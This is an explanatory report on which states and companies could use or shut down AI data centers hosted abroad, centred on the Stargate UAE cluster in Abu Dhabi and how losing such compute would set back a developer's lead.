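# Who controls AI compute hosted abroad, from Gulf data centers to allied clusters

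## What AI compute is and who can act on a data center

The Emirati company G42 is building a data center called Stargate UAE on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, for OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The chips will come from Nvidia, another American company. At full size, the data center will draw 1 gigawatt, enough to power a city like San Diego, according to Epoch AI.

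Stargate UAE is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. Emirati officials have been revising the plan since Iran fired missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its neighbors in 2026. The first phase is going ahead, but the remaining capacity will probably be spread across several sites in the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers by satellite, expects the first 200 megawatts in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028. The newest image behind its entry, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, dates from November 2025 and shows two partly built halls.

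### Chips, models and the lead

AI compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house and power them. A cluster is a large group of these chips linked to work on one job, usually at one site. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Stargate UAE should reach about 2 million H100-equivalents. The largest AI data center now running, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has just under 1.5 million.

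Clusters are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Developers also use a good deal of inference in their own research, to try out ideas on models they already have. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, groups this research inference with training because both feed the next model. It treats sites that do either as more sensitive than sites that only serve customers.

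It is not quite settled whether Stargate UAE will mostly do training or inference. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* stresses how many potential customers are nearby, with up to half the world's population within 2,000 miles. Being near users matters for inference because it shortens the wait for an answer. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes the wider campus as a hub for both training and inference.

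A developer can build a training cluster almost anywhere, but training is hard to move once the cluster is built. Brookings calls training less tied to location because no user is waiting on it. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, ranks it as the hardest AI workload to move. A training job depends on thousands of chips working in sync, with enough power and cooling to run them, so it can move only to another site that already has all of that.

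An AI lead is the number of months of progress by which the most advanced developer or state is ahead of the next. Part of that lead lies in the weights of the best current model, which are easy to move. A hypothetical model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. A one-gigabit line can carry that in about nine hours, and a ten-gigabit line in under one. A thief who copied the weights would have that version of the model.

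Someone who steals a model's weights still lacks the means to run the model for millions of users or train its successor. Both require chips in quantities that nobody can copy or secretly remove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* extrapolated from past growth that within two years the largest training run could require around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Stargate UAE alone would supply about four fifths of that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a gigawatt of such capacity costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE lower, at $30 billion. Stolen weights can close a gap for a while, but keeping a lead requires a steady supply of compute from machines located on some state's territory.

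### Owners, operators and their states

The host state is where the data center is located, here the UAE. The home state is where the AI developer is headquartered, here the United States. The developer, here OpenAI, makes the models and uses the compute but need not own any of it. Owners hold title to the building or the chips, which may belong to different companies. The operator runs the data center day to day.

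It is unclear who will operate the Abu Dhabi cluster. According to the partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, will operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) is less specific, describing the whole campus as operated "in partnership with several US companies". G42 also has one subsidiary, Khazna, that runs data center buildings and another, Core42, that runs chips. The most likely reading is that Emirati staff will maintain the power and cooling while Americans run the computers, but the contracts are not public. Epoch AI lists G42 only as the "likely" owner of the chips.

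Splits like this are normal in the industry. Even inside the United States, Amazon owns the big Indiana site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle is the listed owner of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Abroad, these become splits between countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 537 involved another country's government or companies. That count is broad, because it includes projects where the foreign party supplied only hardware or money, and many of the projects have little to do with AI.

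Stargate UAE has partners of three nationalities, though the announcement is vague about the role of the third, Japan's SoftBank. A project could easily involve four countries. For example, a Singaporean landlord could own a building and the chips inside it in Malaysia, a French cloud company could run the chips, and an American developer could rent all the capacity. Malaysia would be the host state and the United States the home state, but Singapore and France could each give orders to a company the site needs to operate. If the chips were Nvidia's, the United States would also be the supplier's state.

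### The layers of a data center

A government that wants to act on a data center has to go through whoever holds some part of it. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim gives a state control only where the state has enforcement power and the company cooperates. Control over each part therefore depends on who holds it and which state can make that holder obey.

Land and power come first, and the host state has the most control over them. Zanon (2026) estimated in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The partners plan to supply it from nuclear, solar and gas plants run by companies that answer to Emirati authorities. Data centers keep backup generators, mostly diesel, but Epoch AI notes that at the largest sites these increasingly fall well short of the full load.

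The building here includes the chillers, generators and substation around it. This equipment is so large that Epoch AI's analysts use it to identify AI data centers in satellite images. A property or data center company usually holds the building, and the host state's police can physically reach it. In Abu Dhabi, the state would hardly need to send police, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

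Chips usually belong to a cloud company or, as is probably the case here, to a local partner. The American government has the most control over them before they ship, because exporting advanced AI chips requires a government license. Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi, American law may still apply to them, but American officials would need Emirati permission to remove them. Some chips are also easier to steal than others. Brookings contrasts Nvidia's H100, which is small enough to smuggle, with the Cerebras WSE-3, which is much harder to steal.

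A data center depends on two kinds of network. Inside the site, fast links let thousands of chips work as one machine. The operator controls these links, which use Cisco equipment in the Abu Dhabi case. Outside the site, fiber lines connect it to its users and to the developer's engineers. Telecom carriers control those lines, and the host state regulates the carriers on its soil. The state could shut the developer out by ordering the carriers to cut the connection, without touching the chips. If the cables also pass through other countries, those governments could disrupt the connection too.

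The host state and the United States can each act on a data center's operating staff, in different ways. The host state can detain a technician who lives in Abu Dhabi, or refuse a visa to the next one. The United States can order an American employer to bring its staff home. Where staff live matters enough that Amazon has designed a product around it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's European cloud, which the company wholly owns through German subsidiaries but which only residents of the European Union run.

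Access credentials also give people control over a data center. These include the administrator accounts used to command the machines and the encryption keys that make stored data readable. Neither has to be kept near the site. Microsoft, for example, lets some customers keep their keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time, after which Microsoft cannot read the data. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats control of the keys as crucial to keeping legal and operational control of data. At a site run by OpenAI and Oracle, the people with the highest privileges would presumably be in the United States, within reach of American courts and agencies but not Emirati police.

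The developer holds the model weights and guards them closely. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that OpenAI sells access to its models but does not hand them over, even to governments that host its data centers. But chips need a model's weights in memory to run it, so there is a copy in the UAE whenever the cluster there is serving that model. Encryption makes the copy harder to take. The home state can tell OpenAI not to send its best weights abroad, but it has far less influence over a copy that someone has already taken.

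The last layer is spare parts and software updates, which the suppliers control. A data center can run for a while without them, so they are easy to forget. Stargate UAE's suppliers are largely American, so the US government can forbid the next delivery. Allies share this worry. Meinhardt and colleagues cite concerns that European defense agencies, which are deeply tied into Microsoft, Google and Oracle systems, may be exposed to an American "kill switch".

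### Use and denial

A state or company needs nearly all of these layers at once to use a cluster: power, cooling, working chips, people who know the system and the credentials to command it. Control of one layer is normally enough to stop someone else from using it. Cruzes notes that chips without power or cooling are unusable, and the same principle applies to the higher layers. Denial means stopping others from using compute without gaining the use of it oneself. It is far easier than using the compute, and many more parties can do it.

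Some actors who can affect a data center control none of its layers. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks gave Iran no computing power, but Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

If the US and Emirati governments fell out, the Emirati government could shut down Stargate UAE within minutes by cutting its power or its fiber. Using the cluster would be harder, because Emirati engineers would have to take over machines that other people had configured, without the credentials and probably without the suppliers' help. But the Emirati side would have the site, very likely the title to the chips, and a company, Core42, that already runs chips of this kind. The US government could make the site much less useful to anyone by ordering American companies to lock the accounts and stop deliveries,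 but it could not keep OpenAI's work running there against the host's will without sending soldiers.

If the states involved in any such site had a serious dispute, which of them could use the compute, which could only stop others from using it, and for how long?

How long a disruption lasts matters because a lead in AI is measured in months. Locked accounts and cut power are reversible, and a dispute that ends in a week may do the developer little harm, but a bombed data hall is lost until someone rebuilds it. If a host got a seized cluster working, the machines would tend to become less useful to it as parts failed and rivals moved to newer chips. The developer's loss would last until it found or built the same capacity elsewhere. In Abu Dhabi, crews began clearing land in June 2025, and if Epoch AI's forecast holds, the first fifth of the cluster will have taken eighteen months to build.

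## Legal jurisdiction and actual control

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules about a person, place or thing, and several states can have it over the same thing. If the Emirati and American governments gave conflicting orders about Stargate UAE, each would have a legal basis. The data center is on Emirati territory, while OpenAI and Oracle are American companies and the Nvidia chips are American goods.

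### Territory, nationality and origin

Territory is the usual basis for authority over a data center. Richardson and colleagues summarize international law as allowing a state to regulate whatever happens within its borders or has substantial effects there. A host state can therefore license a data center, inspect it, tax it or close it.

Nationality lets a state give orders to its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. At a data center the operator's nationality usually matters most, because the operator can stop the machines. If a French cloud company ran a cluster in Malaysia for an American developer, France could order the cloud company to shut the cluster down, while the United States could order the developer to stop using it. A home state can also pressure its companies without naming a particular site. In November 2026 President Trump's tax threat against companies that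 build abroad added to the risks facing $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026).

American export law is based on origin. The United States regulates advanced AI chips as American technology, and its rules still apply after the chips leave the country. A Malaysian owner selling Nvidia chips to a buyer in a third country could need an American license, even with no American involved in the sale. Origin has weaker standing in international law than territory or nationality, and other governments have sometimes disputed it, but in practice it covers a great deal. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, though they warn that buyers may turn to substitutes over time.

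### Making rules and enforcing them

A state's power to make rules goes much further than its power to enforce them. Congress could pass a law about how Oracle runs computers in Abu Dhabi, but US marshals could not enter the site without Emirati permission. The US government would have to punish Oracle in the United States, where it has its headquarters and much of its business. Export law works similarly, through the threat of refusing licenses for later shipments.

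The host state, by contrast, can send police into the data center but may be unable to operate the machines. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. An Emirati court could give a local technician full legal authority to run the cluster, for example, but the technician would still need the administrator password.

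### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a foreign state could claim authority through the operator. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers, supercomputers or national clouds. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They then recorded 26 variables for each project from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed all the entries manually. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion. Some were only plans, and data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

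A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied hardware or money. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment value as a proxy for compute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
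| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fairly few of these projects, but they operate the expensive ones, and their share is higher still for AI. A government that pays for a domestic data center to escape foreign control may therefore end up with an American operator. Chinese companies accounted for only about 1% of the total value outside China. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators.

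The researchers also roughly estimated that the US government might claim authority over 76% of global compute capacity. They started from another group's figure that 54% of this capacity is in the United States, and added 48% of the remaining 46%. The estimate covers possible legal claims, and the US government could not actually control that much.

The biggest weakness is that more than half of the projects, representing over a third of the total value, have no identified operator. The American share of value would stay at 48% if American companies ran none of these projects and rise to 84% if they ran all of them. Investment is also a crude measure of compute, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. The researchers think they missed many Chinese projects. Their definition of an operator also covers both companies that run the buildings and companies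 that run the computers, although the two control very different layers.

The data also predate the big Gulf deals. At the $30 billion Reuters reported, Stargate UAE alone would equal a twelfth of the whole dataset's value. The general finding that American companies run much of the expensive compute abroad is probably right, but the exact percentages are already out of date.

### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, the best-known example of a law that applies to data abroad, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American authorities demanded the emails, but it was unclear whether an American order could cover them. Congress settled the matter in 2018 by passing the Act. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data that it possesses or controls, wherever the data is, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan explained in *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن..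 حتى لو مخزنة خارج أمريكا* (2026). The authorities still need the right legal process for the type of data they want.

This law is unusually easy to enforce. An engineer in the United States can copy a file from a server in Dublin, so nobody has to enter the Irish data center or ask the Irish police for help. If the company refuses, an American court can punish it at home. The main technical obstacle is encryption whose keys only the customer holds.

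The CLOUD Act is less relevant to who could control a cluster, because it makes companies disclose data, which is easy to move. In principle, an order could cover model weights that a customer had stored with an American cloud company, since weights are data. But the United States could not use such an order to bring the chips back or keep them running.

Other governments have objected to the law, partly because it can put a company under contradictory obligations. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, sets conditions for sending personal information to foreign authorities, and an American order can demand a transfer that those conditions forbid. France has a security certification for cloud services, SecNumCloud, which a French official described as a way to keep foreign states from taking European data outside a European legal framework. On November 23, 2026, Secretary of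 State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against such concerns and gave them until December 19 to raise the matter, Al Bayan reported, citing Reuters. Rubio criticized the French certification and a proposed EU law on cloud and AI, and mentioned a debate in Malaysia about the CLOUD Act. Richardson and colleagues note that China also requires its companies to hand over data stored abroad.

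### Opposite orders to one operator

Companies can often negotiate their way through a dispute over data, but they would have less room to negotiate over an order to run or stop a cluster. Suppose an American cloud company runs a cluster in a Gulf state, where a local company owns the building and the chips. The cloud company's local subsidiary has 200 employees at the site, of whom 20 are American, 60 are citizens of the host state and 120 come from other countries. The company keeps its most powerful administrator accounts at its headquarters in Texas. It has $500 million in cash and equipment in the host state and $50 billion in the United States.

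After a political rupture, the US government orders the company to stop all work at the site by midnight, but the host state orders it to keep the cluster running.

American courts have jurisdiction over the executives and senior engineers in Texas, and the host's police cannot arrest them there. They also have far more to lose at home than abroad. They almost certainly obey the American order, which they can do from their desks by ending the jobs on the cluster and locking the accounts.

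The site manager is in a much worse position. Headquarters tells the American employees to come home, but the host can stop them at the airport or arrest them for breaking its order. The employees who are citizens of the host state will probably do what their own government wants, because the American order binds their employer but gives US officials no practical hold over them. Many of the others may try to leave. The host can also take over the subsidiary, which is incorporated under host law, and appoint a new director.

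The host then freezes the company's bank accounts, seizes its equipment and makes local staff hand over whatever passwords they have. If the company designed its system well, those passwords open only minor accounts. The US government has little need to punish a company that obeyed, but it could fine one that hesitated.

By morning the developer's work has stopped. Under its own order, the host now has the building, the chips and some of the staff, and the cluster may still have power and cooling. But because of the American order, nobody on site can run the cluster as before.

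If the orders were reversed, with the US government telling the company to keep working and the host telling it to stop, the host would win more easily. Even if every employee tried to obey the US order, the host could cut the power and have police shut off the backup generators. An order to stop is therefore easier to enforce than an order to keep going, whichever state gives it.

The operator's nationality greatly affects the result. If a local company such as G42's subsidiary Core42 held the administrator accounts, the US government could not order it to stop on grounds of nationality. It would have to rely on export law and threaten the company's future chip supplies, and the cluster could keep running in the meantime. The unpublished contracts for Stargate UAE are therefore very important. The governments would probably try to negotiate first, and Richardson and colleagues expect American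 claims over foreign sites to need such diplomacy.

### Immunity by treaty

A host state could try to reassure foreign companies by giving up some of its authority in advance. The model for this is the data embassy, a data center that one state uses on another's territory under special legal protection. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the agreement for the first one in June 2017. *Projet de loi 7185* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, contains its text. Monaco opened its own in Luxembourg in July 2021 (Luxembourg government, *E-embassies in Luxembourg*).

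The Estonian agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's police, courts and army may not search or requisition them, or enter without Estonia's approval. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own sites and treat the site's communications like those of a diplomatic mission. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Even after it ends, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to a representative of Estonia. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the data as it does its own archives.

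Despite the name, the site is not an embassy. Luxembourg's government explained in a memorandum, which the Chambre des Députés published with the bill, that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Estonia preferred a separate treaty to being the first country to test the Convention in court, as Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. The agreement also gives people no immunity, according to the memorandum, so a treaty like this one would not protect the site manager in the example above.

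Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader arrangement that could cover private companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law was open for public consultation from April 14 to May 14, 2025. A foreign government could run a "private hub" with immunities it negotiates with the Kingdom. In an "extended hub", an approved company would host data for a foreign state under that state's laws. In a "virtual hub", a local provider would hold the data, but the courts of the customer's country would have exclusive jurisdiction over it. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* lists software and data among the protected content. Model weights would probably be protected, but the chips would not.

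The draft hub law appears to have gone no further. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) lists nine new Saudi policies and drafts on AI and data, but not the hub law. The draft may have helped the Kingdom anyway. Analysts told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the offer of embassy status could help Saudi Arabia obtain American chips, and Nvidia announced a first shipment of 18,000 chips while the law was still a draft.

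Even if the Kingdom passed the law, its government could still intervene in the hubs or end the arrangements behind them. Saudi officials could enter a private hub in an emergency. O'Connell's *KSA* (2025) gives fires and national emergencies as examples, and a national emergency is when a government might most want a data center. The Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. According to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), virtual hubs would then have a transition period of 120 days, while the agreement with each foreign state would set the period for other hubs. A company could copy its data out in 120 days, but it could not build another large cluster in that time. Estonia's promise of 24 months would be far more useful to an AI developer.

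Inviolability stops routine searches, keeps creditors and local courts away from the equipment, and makes a seizure an open breach of a treaty. But a host can stop a cluster without entering it. Luxembourg has to provide Estonia's premises "in full working condition", yet the agreement never mentions electricity. If Luxembourg cut the power or blocked the gate, Estonia could go to arbitration, but the power could stay off while the tribunal was being formed. Each side would have two months to choose an arbitrator, and Estonia could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill any empty seats only after three months.

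Estonia accepts this risk because Luxembourg is a friendly state and the site is largely a backup for systems at home, so Estonia would still have its records if Luxembourg shut the site down. An AI developer can also back up its model weights, but it cannot keep a gigawatt of chips in reserve.

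## How much of an AI lead could sit abroad

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, puts almost three quarters of advanced AI clusters there as of May 2025, and less than 5% in the European Union. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less compute than the one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

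A newer count by Epoch AI is based on customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and ship them from there. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is rising, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

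That leaves about 18% for every other country, but it doesn't show how much of that 18% American developers use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use a cluster remotely from anywhere. Ownership figures give a rough upper limit on the share of the largest American owners' compute that is abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if they owned every chip outside the United States and China, those chips would be only about a quarter of their compute (18 divided by 71). The true average must be lower, because governments and other companies own some of the 18%, but one of the five could still be well above the average.

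### What each developer has abroad

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers were using at the end of 2025, but does not break it down by country. For some companies, the locations of the big sites are enough to roughly estimate that breakdown.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 550,000 were in Memphis. Its other reported sites, in Portland and Georgia, are also American. Anthropic had a million or more, about half of it in Indiana, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of xAI's older Memphis data center. Where Anthropic's cloud suppliers house the rest is less clear.

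It is much harder to estimate how much Google and Microsoft rely on foreign data centers for their own AI development, because they run cloud services around the world and other people use much of their compute. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's best guess is that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used a little under half. A full list of Google's foreign data centers would therefore not show how much DeepMind depends on them. Epoch AI has no estimate of how much compute Microsoft uses to develop its own models.

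OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running on 1.9 gigawatts. None of that was at Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI still listed as under construction on November 23, 2026. The site's future share depends on how fast the rest of OpenAI's compute grows. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, the full Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi would be about 8% of the total. Measured in chips, the share would be about 7%. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which would take it to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Stargate UAE would have 2 million of them. Any foreign capacity that OpenAI rents from cloud companies would add to the share abroad.

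Even the 2 million H100-equivalents are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year for the site. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running about that many chips in December 2025, which amounted to only about 250,000 H100-equivalents. To reach 2 million by early 2028, the partners need much faster chips, bigger licenses or both.

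Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have only around 11% of world compute by the end of the decade, even though it counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. American plans are also very large. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in late 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 4.2 million at another in Shackelford County, Texas. Each would be more than twice the size of the Abu Dhabi cluster.

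### Training, customers and research

Losing 8% of its compute would hurt a developer more or less depending on what those chips were doing.

Customer inference is the easiest work to move. A developer normally keeps copies of its model at several sites, and each copy needs only a small part of a cluster. If one site is lost, engineers can redirect its requests within minutes, provided other chips are free, and users near that site wait slightly longer. But free chips are hard to find. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. A developer that lost a site would therefore probably have to slow its service or turn customers away.

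Companies other than the developer run some of this inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on compute equal to perhaps another quarter of OpenAI's total. If a foreign government shut down part of that compute, both companies would lose revenue, but OpenAI's research would hardly be affected.

Inference for automated research, in which AI systems write code and run experiments for the developer, is about as easy to move, because it also splits into many separate jobs and no customer is waiting for the results. But it matters far more to the lead, because it is used to build the next model. It is also growing. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

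A large training run is hard to move because the few sites that could take it over are usually busy. An interruption doesn't normally destroy the run, though, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model and the training software's internal state, and can restart from the latest one. They lose the work done since that checkpoint and the time spent waiting for another cluster.

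In a dispute with a host, a developer's losses depend largely on whether it has stored the latest checkpoint outside the host country. The weights of the hypothetical two-trillion-weight model fill four terabytes. A checkpoint might be six times as large, or about 25 terabytes, because it also holds several running totals for each weight. Copying that much over a ten-gigabit line takes less than six hours, so the developer could send a checkpoint home every night. If the host then cut the connection on day 60 of a 90-day run, the nightly copies would limit the lost training to about a day instead of all 60. The developer would also lose the time it took to free up a comparable cluster.

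Because chips can switch between uses, the developer can also choose which uses to cut. Suppose half of its compute serves customers and it loses 8% of the total. It could keep all its training and research going if it cut the compute that serves customers by 16%. It would lose revenue and perhaps some customers, leaving less money for future chips, but its lead would be almost unchanged for the first few months. Sources disagree about how much room developers have to do this. In a footnote, Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", and a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear.

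### Turning a loss into months

A simple formula gives the size of the setback. Call the developer's compute before the loss 1, and suppose it loses a share *s*. It has 1 − *s* left. If its compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has (1 − *s*) × *g*^*t*. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for *t* gives the time it takes to get back to where it was:

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

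If a developer's compute triples every year, losing 10% of it sets the developer back about five weeks, and losing half sets it back 7.6 months. The developer then reaches every later level of compute late by the same amount.

A reasonable guess is that the world's AI computing capacity triples each year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth may be slowing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the latest year, although the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster because newer chips are especially good at running them.

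For a leading developer, *g* should be higher. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and its spending since then suggests a similar rate. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, so that implies roughly fourfold annual growth in compute. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending implies about fivefold growth in compute. Four is the best current value of *g* for OpenAI, and the lower values show what happens if growth slows.

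| Share of compute lost | Setback at 2.6× a year | Setback at 3.3× a year | Setback at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.0 month | 0.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.3 months | 1.1 months | 0.9 months |
| 25% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months | 7.0 months | 6.0 months |

If the UAE shut OpenAI out of the finished Abu Dhabi cluster in early 2028, the formula gives a setback of about three weeks. That is much shorter than the roughly two years it takes to build a new data center in the United States, because OpenAI would already have other sites under construction, and the next one to open would make up for the lost capacity.

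The formula can overstate the setback because it shrinks the developer's future growth along with its present compute. Chips on order for other sites, such as one in Texas, would still arrive. If every addition planned for those sites came on time, the setback would be ln(1 + *s*)/ln(*g*). For a developer that lost half its compute while growing fourfold a year, that is 3.5 months instead of six.

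The calculation is too optimistic in other ways. It counts only total compute, so it leaves out the time a developer might wait for a free cluster after a training run is interrupted. Twenty scattered sites may have as many chips in total as the lost site and still be no use for the run. The calculation also assumes that growth continues. If the crisis that closed the site also delayed shipments of chips or power equipment, *g* would fall, and a developer whose compute grew 1.5 times a year would need more than three months to recover from a 10% loss.

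A setback would matter more if AI did most of the research. If automated research tripled the pace, a developer set back three weeks would lose as much progress as it does now in nine. The missing chips would also have been doing some of that research, so the developer would improve its models more slowly while it caught up, and a rival with all its compute would not. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. It depends on whether research is limited mainly by compute or by something else, such as good ideas or the time experiments take.

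### The argument that hosting gives a say over the lead

Brookings warns that if much of the American AI sector came to depend on foreign sites, the host states could gain leverage over American decisions, because moving would be so costly. It compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, though it doubts that AI data centers will ever be as concentrated. Applied to a single developer and a single host, the argument has four premises:

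1. A large share of the developer's compute is in the host state.
2. The developer cannot replace that compute in time to keep its lead.
3. The host can deny the developer the use of it.
4. The host's leaders know all this.

A host can easily deny a developer the use of a cluster, as the power and fiber examples showed, whether or not it could run the cluster itself. It is harder to judge what the host's leaders know, since a developer can keep quiet about what it runs where. The most doubtful parts of the argument are how large a share sits abroad and how hard that share would be to replace.

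No Gulf state meets the first premise for OpenAI today, and hosting 8% of OpenAI's compute in 2028 would be a weak case. A strong case would be a host that could set back a developer growing fourfold a year by three months. By the same formula, the host would need about 29% of the developer's compute, which for OpenAI at 12 gigawatts is about 3.5 gigawatts in one country. The planned 5-gigawatt campus would be enough if OpenAI used about 70% of it, but only the first gigawatt is under construction.

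The host would not need much of the world's compute, however. If world capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, 29% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2027 would be about 4% of the global total. National shares like Carnegie's can therefore look reassuring even when one developer is heavily exposed to one government. Spreading the chips around the country, as the UAE now plans to do, doesn't reduce that exposure. According to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), the new sites will be smaller and hardened. That should protect them better against missiles, but the same government could still cut off all of them.

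A developer that loses compute abroad can sometimes replace it without building anything, as Anthropic's deal in Memphis shows. The data center Anthropic rented there has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, up to 30% of what the company had at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one, nearly what OpenAI spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. The deal also depended on a rival having a whole data center to spare. OpenAI would need almost seven times as much compute as the Memphis site has to replace Stargate UAE, and if a regional crisis had closed several Gulf sites at once, other developers would be bidding for the same chips.

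The second premise, then, mostly fails for inference, because the developer can move the work and ration its remaining compute. The premise is much more plausible for a big training run. Every site that has held the record for largest AI data center since August 2024 is in the United States, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. If that trend continues, the record would pass 5 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, far exceeding Stargate UAE.

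But the record holder may belong to a competitor, so OpenAI may not be able to use it. OpenAI's Abilene site is due to reach only 1 million H100-equivalents, and its much larger sites in New Mexico and Shackelford County are not due to be finished until late 2028. Depending on how much of those two sites is running earlier in 2028, Stargate UAE could be one of OpenAI's largest clusters for most of that year. If OpenAI put its most important training run there, the Emirati government could delay the next model for as long as OpenAI needed to free up capacity in the United States, even though the site held only 8% of OpenAI's compute.

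## What a host state would gain by seizing a cluster

The fear that a host state might seize an AI cluster predates the Gulf deals. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay he wrote after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that companies were already planning the clusters that might train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He saw three dangers in putting these clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships. The host could steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China. It could seize the data centers "when the AGI race gets hot" and run AGI itself. Even if it only implied such a threat, the United States would be at a dictator's mercy.

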